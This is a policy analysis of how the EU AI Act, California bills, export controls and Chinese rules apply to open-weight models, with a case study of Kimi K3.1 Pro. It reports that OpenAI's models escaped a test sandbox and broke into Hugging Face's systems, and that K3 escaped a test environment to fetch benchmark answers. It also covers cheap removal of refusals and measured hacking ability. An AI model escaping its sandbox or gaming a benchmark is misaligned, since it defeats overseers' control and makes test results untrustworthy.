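The companies behind the July industry letter claimed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. An incident that month gives their claim some support. During internal security tests, OpenAI's models escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey, the commercial models they first tried refused to process the material because it contained real attack commands. They finished the job with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence in-house.

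The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block defenders at a bad moment, but it doesn't establish that only public weights could have helped. A hosted service could give identified emergency teams a version with fewer restrictions, or a developer could supply them with a private copy. More users improve security only if they turn the flaws they find into working patches that people install. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, but gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed them.

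Attackers have a greater advantage in biology, as Amodei argued, because defences take a long time to develop and distribute, and a model can help with only part of that work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* warns that a new pathogen of the most dangerous class could kill millions of people, with "few available societal safeguards". In Commey's terms, the defenders' rate μ is very low, so even a head start of several months would protect few people.

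Attackers in biology also face obstacles, such as the need for laboratory skill and DNA suppliers' checks on orders. These obstacles lower the risk from a given level of ability, but publishing a model does little to strengthen them. In cybersecurity, publishing a model that finds software flaws can directly help the people who fix them. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept a small added risk in cybersecurity when defenders are ready to use the model, but refuse an equally small one in biology.

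## Modified copies, hosting sites and foreign publishers

A model that adds little risk at release may add much more after other people retrain it. The law then has to determine who is responsible for the modified copy, and that person or company may be outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

### The European one-third test

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market under their own name. The Act does not specify when someone who alters another company's model becomes the provider of a new one. In its guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it compares two amounts of compute:

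*compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original*

The Commission chose a ratio because the same retraining takes more compute on a larger model. With a single fixed threshold, people who modify large models would have reached it sooner than people doing the same work on small ones.

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the line for anyone modifying it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of a hundred books, takes far less:

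6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹

That is about one five-hundred-thousandth of the line. At the chip price used earlier, $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $34. To cross the line, the modifier would have to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used, which would cost about $18 million.

Training on fewer than ten million tokens can be enough to remove a model's refusals. A modification can therefore greatly change the risk without changing who is responsible, and the person who made it has none of a provider's duties.

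The Commission justifies the threshold on the grounds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should plan for smaller ones. That is fair for the removal of refusals, since any developer can predict that someone will try it. But few developers test modifications all the way up to the threshold. If Meta had tested Llama 3.1 against an attacker with $1 million for computing, the minimum that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, it would have left out every modification costing between $1 million and $18 million. The people making those modifications would have had no duty to test them either. If the original model does not have systemic risk, neither its developer nor the person making a small modification has safety duties under the Act, however dangerous the modified model is.

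Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it use a fallback threshold. If the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make duties apply to modifiers sooner. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its normal threshold is about 10²⁴, while the fallback would be about a thirtieth of that.

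A modifier who crosses the threshold becomes a provider, but has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties for the altered model.

The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". It could also argue that a modification that uses little compute counts if it makes a model much more dangerous, because the compute ratio is only an indicator of significant change. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, a modifier below the threshold could reasonably assume that the duties do not apply.

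### SB 1047 and the first developer's responsibility

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Below those thresholds, it would have remained a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

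The compute threshold was fixed, so it equaled slightly less than a third of the original training compute for a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, but only 6% for one trained with 5 × 10²⁶. Falling chip prices could have made the cost test work against the first developer. At the chip price above, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million. If prices fell by more than three-quarters, the same fine-tuning would cost less than $10 million, and the result would still count as a derivative of the first developer's model. A state agency could have changed the definition from 2027.

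The bill differed most from the European rules in how it treated modifications below the threshold, because it extended the original developer's duties to derivatives. The law firm Foley (2024) explains that the July 2024 version prohibited developers from making a covered model or a derivative available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable critical harm. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the state could seek a fine if a developer's failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled such harm.

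According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an early version of the bill counted a "hazardous capability" even if it appeared only after fine-tuning or other changes made after training. The harm it could enable also had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, so the definition combined a worst-case test with a form of marginal risk.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that developers could not predict every use of their models and that holding them liable for other people's misuse would discourage open release. The bill's supporters replied that it required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and only from companies that could spend $100 million on a training run. Those companies were also the only ones able to test a model before its release.

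Each side's argument fits some modifications better than others. A developer can foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals, and can measure the result in advance, but it cannot foresee what a laboratory will teach the model from years of private experiments. A court applying a standard of reasonable care could distinguish these cases, but a developer would not know exactly where the court would draw the line until after a disaster. The European ratio is much easier to apply but does not distinguish between the two cases.

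SB 53, the law that California passed instead, has no separate category for derivatives. Because fine-tuning counts towards the law's compute total, a company that lightly fine-tuned someone else's model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, could arguably become a frontier developer.

### Responsibility for a change in capability

A law could instead make a modifier responsible for raising a model's dangerous abilities. Worst-case testing provides a way to divide the responsibility. In the notation used earlier, *C(w, B)* is the highest score that an attacker with budget *B* can reach from weights *w*, and *L* is the danger line. If *w′* stands for the altered weights, the modifier becomes responsible when

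*C(w, B) < L and C(w′, B) ≥ L*

The first developer is responsible for anything an attacker with budget *B* could have done to the original model, and the modifier is responsible for taking the model over the line with more money, better methods or data that the testers lacked. If a biology start-up retrains a harmless open-weight model on its own laboratory records and publishes a version that crosses the line, the start-up is responsible, even if the training cost only a few thousand dollars.

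This trigger would also exclude large but harmless projects. A company that trained Llama 3.1 on six trillion tokens of text in African languages would exceed the European threshold, but the training might not make the model any better at biology or hacking.

Someone who only strips the refusals from Alder's model would not meet the condition, because the original test already accounted for that. Alder would remain responsible for publishing a model whose refusals anyone could strip. Legislators could still ban knowingly distributing the stripped version. They would also need a rule for people who make an already dangerous model more dangerous.

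The weakness of a capability trigger is that most people who modify models don't know how theirs would score on a virology test. Thousands of people fine-tune open-weight models, and few could pay for even one proper evaluation. For a compute test, they need only the amount of compute they used, which they can work out from their own records.

A law could reduce the burden by requiring tests only from people who publish altered weights and trained them on listed subjects, such as virology or software exploits. They could start with the cheap first-stage test and go further only if the result came close to the threshold. These rules would miss some dangerous copies, especially if the makers lied about their training data. They would still be a better basis for safety duties than compute, which works well enough for deciding who must update the documentation.

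### Models found dangerous after release

The danger can grow even when nobody modifies the weights. Testers may have missed an ability, or someone may write better agent software that lets the same model carry out a longer attack.

The European Commission expects developers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing them throughout their lifecycle, which begins with pretraining and continues after release. It can also designate a model as having systemic risk long after publication. A developer that has persuaded the Commission that its model presents no systemic risk must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. The American state laws have no equivalent to designation.

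The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could comply within hours. An open-weight developer can delete only its own copies, but it can still warn hosting sites and cloud companies, give defenders the test results in confidence and publish a safer replacement. Most businesses would probably switch to a replacement that worked as well, but attackers would have no reason to.

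Developers can do some of this faster if they prepare before release. A regulator could require them to list the main hosts, give outsiders a way to report dangerous findings and decide who receives them first. A dangerous finding should also delay the developer's next release if the new model might have the same ability, and that delay may be a regulator's most useful response.

How long these duties should last is harder to settle. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a developer to keep its full safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years. An open-weight model may remain available somewhere for decades, long after a small developer has closed. Public authorities would then have to deal with the danger themselves, for instance by helping organisations install patches or by tightening checks on DNA orders.

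### Hosting sites and cloud companies

A few well-known sites host many of the altered copies, so they could act against more of them than any single developer could. But under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that uploads its model to someone else's repository is the provider, not the repository. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and a host that ignores a valid report can lose its protection from liability. It is unsettled whether model weights can count as illegal content because their developer skipped the AI Act's safety duties.

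A legislator could give hosts limited duties, such as removing a file when a regulator identifies it as dangerous, recording which model each copy came from and running an automatic test on new uploads. Hosts could also check who is downloading a sensitive model. The Commission accepts reasonable identity checks even under an open-source licence, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. These measures would make a dangerous version harder for casual users to find, but would not stop people from sharing files directly or using a site abroad.

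Cloud companies control computing power, which attackers can't copy. Mowshowitz notes that SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of sufficiently large customers. Such checks might reveal someone training a new frontier model, but they would be very unlikely to catch a customer spending $34 to remove the refusals from an old one.

Running the largest models is easier to detect, because few people own the dozens of chips that a model like Kimi K3 needs. But a cloud company that rents out those chips does not know what a customer is running unless it inspects the work, and many organisations choose open weights precisely to keep their data private. The case for duties is stronger for companies that sell access to an open-weight model through an API, because they already handle the requests and can apply much the same controls as the developer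 of a closed model. Attackers would then need their own hardware, which is hard to get for the largest models but not for a model that runs on a laptop.

### Models published abroad

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the provider is based elsewhere. Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for direct download in the EU counts as putting it on the market, even if the download is free. The model must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, so the Act may not cover a hobbyist's release, but it probably covers a company in Beijing that publishes weights to attract customers.

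Foreign developers can avoid becoming providers by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. The exclusion has to cover products that contain the model as well as the model itself. If another company then builds the model into a product sold in the EU, that company becomes the provider. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to the models from people and companies based in the EU but lets Europeans use products that contain them, so its exclusion might not be enough.

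This arrangement lets the Commission pursue someone inside the EU when the original developer is out of reach. It works better for documentation than for safety testing, because a small software firm in Lisbon cannot perform the tests that a foreign laboratory skipped before publication. The Commission can fine the laboratory, but a company with no European assets or customers may not pay.

American export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so they can stop a company from sending private weights to a foreign buyer. But they do not apply to "published" technology. Under the export rules quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, technology counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that the withdrawn 2025 rule therefore gave developers a reason to publish their weights.

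The government can act quickly against a hosted model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, which it could not have done if the weights had been public.

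The Commerce Department later reversed the decision, but by then other publishers had taken advantage of it. According to an article in Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the decision and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own as free from the risk of export controls. The article presents all three as responses to Washington. The timing and advertising may well have been responses, but GLM-5.2 must have been in development long before the order.

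The US government's leverage over a foreign open-weight developer is mostly indirect. It could put the company on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to it. This might deprive the company of chips or software for its next model, but would not remove models already downloaded from anyone's computer. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not done this over distillation by mid-October. The American response consisted mainly of technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchasing and support for domestic open models. Export controls could still help enforce an international testing rule if developers had to follow it to get American chips, but only for developers that need those chips.

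### China's controls on releasing weights

Since many of the best open-weight models come from China, the Chinese government can stop their publication far more effectively than the US or the EU can. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly even barring their public release. Nine days after that report, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

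Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a compromise in which developers would release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the main targets in its title. The ministry's explanation, published in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), treats the ways of taking a restricted technology abroad very differently:

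| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishing the technology as open source | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
| Sharing technology that is already public | No control |
| Installing a model on servers abroad | Licence required |
| Installing it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Offering it through an API, website or app | No control |

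The draft also bans the export of some technologies, including the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It puts AI-assisted discovery of software flaws on the restricted list. The ministry did not explain how it would treat a general-purpose model that can do both. A leading coding model might fit that description, and its treatment would depend largely on the technical limits in the final text.

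The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a national lead, but as a test of danger it has the same fault as the European comparison with frontier models.

Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, pending the final rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives 15 November as the end of the public consultation. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account also said companies could carry on with their commercial plans.

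Observers disagree about where this will lead. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times columnist argued that Beijing was not stopping the releases but was making clear that it could.

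The columnist's reading fits the text best. An automatic licence hardly slows a release, but developers have to file before publishing, and officials could later start refusing licences. Refusals would not affect models that are already public, and the stated reasons for the controls combine the danger of misuse with national interest. A foreign regulator should not assume that China will hold back the models that worry the regulator most, or that China will publish every model. The possibility that China will withhold some models weakens the argument that American limits are pointless because Chinese weights will spread anyway.

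### American speech law and a licence to publish

A rule requiring permission to publish weights in the United States would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require government permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

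The nearest precedents concern computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software without an export licence. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before a final decision. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government could regulate what the program did even though the code was also speech.

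Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody writes them by hand or can read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. A court could treat them as part of a machine. But it could also treat publishing them as expression, since researchers publish weights for colleagues to study and a model's main product is text. If it did, but found that a law was aimed at what the weights do, it would probably ask whether the law served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule about breaking into networks should do better under that test than one about explaining biology, which comes closer to restricting information because of its content.

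If the First Amendment does apply, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship suggests what a licensing rule would need. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to maintain a ban and prove there that the film was unprotected. For model weights, these requirements favour a published threshold for danger and a fixed deadline for the tests. An unwritten "overall assessment" would give officials the kind of discretion that courts distrust, and a classified benchmark would make it hard for a developer to contest a refusal.

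These protections would shift some of the risk of error to the public. If the regulator missed its deadline or could not prove its case, the developer could publish the model, and a better test a month later would come too late to stop the release. Congress could give officials more time by starting the review earlier in development. It could also require developers to test and give notice before release, but not to get permission. That rule would be easier to defend in court but would leave the final decision to the developer.

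## Kimi K3.1 Pro put through the existing rules

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. By early December it led the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison. It is probably subject to the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, but probably not to the American state laws. Whether it counts under the voluntary federal scheme is secret.

### What Moonshot has disclosed

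K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI opened to users on 16 July and published later that month. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active for any one token, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more post-training, so it should have the same number of active parameters.

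Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights from Hugging Face and run the model independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a custom licence. K3 also came with its own licence, which the study notes *Kimi K3* by Diogenes / Oratis describe as more restrictive than the MIT and Apache licences on the accompanying code.

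The number of training tokens is harder to find. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* covers the 47-page document in detail but does not give the number. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the newer model's announcement omits training data and compute. Moonshot did not release K3's training datasets either, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

The announcement's main safety evidence is a hacking test. Maier's summary mentions no test for biological weapons.

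### What the hacking score measures

As Moonshot did more post-training, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier, the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to write an exploit that makes the program run any code the attacker chooses.

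Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with the data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%. These percentages match 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks solved out of 21. If the test was that small, removing the data lowered the score by two tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise from K3's 7 to the released model's 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

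K3.1 Pro probably kept some of its hacking knowledge despite the removal, because it inherited whatever K3 had learned in pretraining and the general coding tasks that Moonshot kept teach many of the same skills. The 90.5% score shows that K3's weights can be trained into a stronger hacking model with suitable data and enough compute. An attacker who fine-tuned the released model might recover some of that difference.

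Even an exact score would not show whether the model is dangerous. The test starts from a known flaw and a hint, so it does not measure whether the model can find a new flaw or move through a defended network. Moonshot also has not published a score at which it would have withheld the weights. It said it aimed to avoid open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Moonshot judged that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison supports a claim about marginal risk, but a model behind the frontier can still help criminals.

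### What independent testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI tested K3 while Moonshot was still hosting it. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. One test used 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% for progress towards working exploits, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the final step of running code of its choice. The strongest models reached that step on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

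Moonshot's test required the same final step, and K3 completed it on a third of the tasks. The two tests used different software and gave different help, so a danger threshold set as a percentage on one cannot be applied to the other. A law that set its threshold at "50% on an exploit test" would have to name the test.

K3 did better on AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, also found K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, although K3's research into new flaws did not produce a confirmed way to exploit them.

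K3's behavior also gave testers a reason to examine more than its hacking skill. Constantin reports that the model drew scrutiny in August for escaping a restricted test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

Little can be inferred from these results about K3.1 Pro, which scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gave the first government result for the new model on 8 December, almost five weeks after the weights became public. AISI used three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. It found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

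Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to do. Neither finished the hardest network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so. Each successful attack cost about $42.

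There were too few attempts for three successes against two to show which model is better. The networks also had no active defenders. But AISI used K3.1 Pro exactly as Moonshot had released it, and the model refused nothing, so removing its refusals, the usual first stage of worst-case testing, would hardly change these results. The tests did not measure how much further a specialist could raise the model's ability by fine-tuning it for hacking.

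### Two estimates of training compute

A low estimate assumes that Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as its predecessor. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion for that model, so pretraining K3 would have taken:

6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

This is about 3% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and it leaves out all post-training. Training on another 500 billion tokens would reach the threshold. While developing K3, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated computers in which the model could practise or take tests. An average of just under 10,000 training tokens per sandbox would add up to 500 billion, and a long coding task can use many times that average. Moonshot also trained nine specialist versions of K3 and distilled them into one, then added much more post-training for K3.1 Pro.

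A high estimate assumes 50 trillion tokens, more than the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025, and as much compute again for post-training:

2 × 6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵

The true figure could lie outside this range, but reaching the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ would take the equivalent of 160 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Moonshot used for K2.

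### Classifying the model

Training K3.1 Pro almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ operations, counting post-training, so the EU's AI Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. Moonshot sells access to its models and Europeans can download the weights, so the company has probably placed K3.1 Pro on the EU market unless the licence clearly excludes the EU.

Moonshot could contest the presumption, but its own announcement would make that difficult. In it, the company claims that K3.1 Pro matches or approaches the strongest closed models, with 65.7% on a test of coding agents against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Removing the hacking data or using an open-source licence would not take the model out of the category.

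If the total were somehow below the threshold, the model would qualify only if the Commission designated it. AISI's result would be useful evidence, but officials would have to decide whether a model that matches a closed model from June is still among the most advanced in December.

K3.1 Pro is not a frontier model under California's law, because both estimates of its training compute are below 10²⁶ operations. The New York and Illinois laws use the same threshold and don't take effect until January. Moonshot's revenue would matter only if the company had trained another model above the threshold.

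Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, alleges that Moonshot secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, according to Forkast. If that is true, the distillation clause in the definition that New York's legislature first passed might have covered K3. Fable would also have had to count as a frontier model, which is uncertain because most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Kaplan.

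**The federal scheme.** The public still doesn't know whether the scheme now covers open models, and the NSA's capability line is classified. A line at the level of Mythos 5 would probably include K3.1 Pro, while one at the level of GPT-6.2 Astra might not. Either way, Moonshot could decline to take part. Moonshot also released the weights 12 days after the hosted launch, which is less than the 30 days the scheme allows for government access.

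**The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework.** K3.1 Pro is close enough to the frontier in hacking for this voluntary framework to apply. A green rating would be hard to justify, because the model can take over a small, undefended corporate network for $42 without any fine-tuning. The choice between yellow and red depends on whether a worst-case version crosses the red line for cyberattacks, which is unknown from AISI's tests because they covered only the unmodified model.

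Moonshot's release does not fit the yellow zone well. Moonshot hosted the model before publishing its weights, but it had promised the weights by a fixed date and did not make their release depend on outside results. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change in training data or post-training methods. Moonshot changed both for K3.1 Pro, so the July assessment of K3 could not replace a new one.

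| Rule | Result for K3.1 Pro | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk rules | In scope, on the estimates | Compute passes 10²⁵ once post-training counts |
| California's SB 53 | Out of scope, on the estimates | Compute is below 10²⁶ |
| New York's RAISE Act | Out of scope, on the estimates | Compute is below 10²⁶; not yet in force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Out of scope, on the estimates | Compute is below 10²⁶; not yet in force |
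| US voluntary framework | Undetermined | Its coverage of open models and its capability line are secret |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | In scope; yellow or red zone undetermined | Hacking ability is near the frontier; worst-case ability is unknown |

### Hypothetical variants

Each variant below is hypothetical and changes one fact about K3.1 Pro. The half-compute version keeps all of K3.1 Pro's abilities, and the small derivative keeps most of its hacking skill.

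| Hypothetical change | EU systemic risk | State laws | US framework | Concordia AI and Z.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed instead of open | In | Out | Undetermined | Out (was in) |
| American developer | In | Out | Undetermined | In |
| Half the compute | Undetermined (was in) | Out | Undetermined | In |
| Small derivative | Out for its maker (was in) | Out | Undetermined | In |

If Moonshot had kept the weights private, the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework would not apply, because it covers only open-weight models. Whether the federal rules would cover the model would still be unknown, but only because the capability threshold is secret. If the hosted K3.1 Pro refused nothing, hosting would reduce the danger only if Moonshot used filters or account checks to keep criminals from using the model in the same way.

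The answers would be the same if the developer were in the United States. If the company had another model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in revenue, California would treat it as a large frontier developer, but it would still not have to publish a transparency report for K3.1 Pro. China's registration rule for exports of listed AI technologies would not apply to the company, and American export controls would not stop it from publishing the weights.

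Halving the compute gives a range of 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which includes the European threshold. If the total fell below the threshold, the safety duties would apply only after the Commission designated the model, even though it could attack the same networks. Until then, whether Moonshot had to document the model would depend on the licence. Such a model may exist soon. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) puts K3's efficiency gain at about 2.5 times over K2, which came out a year earlier. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability halves in about nine months.

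For the small derivative, suppose a firm deletes most of K3.1 Pro's experts, leaving 50 billion active parameters, and trains what remains on 10 billion tokens to restore its hacking skill. The training takes:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 3 × 10²¹

At the chip price used earlier, this costs about $4,000. If the firm neither knew nor could estimate how much compute Moonshot had used, the EU's fallback threshold for modifiers would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thousand times what the firm used. The firm would not become a provider with its own duties. Moonshot would still have duties for the original model, but it could not have tested the firm's version before releasing the original.

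The derivative could be more dangerous than the original because far more people could run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for K3, while a small enough derivative might fit on a single server. Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, that wider access would be a reason not to publish it, but the EU's compute test would allow the firm to publish it without the safety duties that apply to K3.1 Pro.
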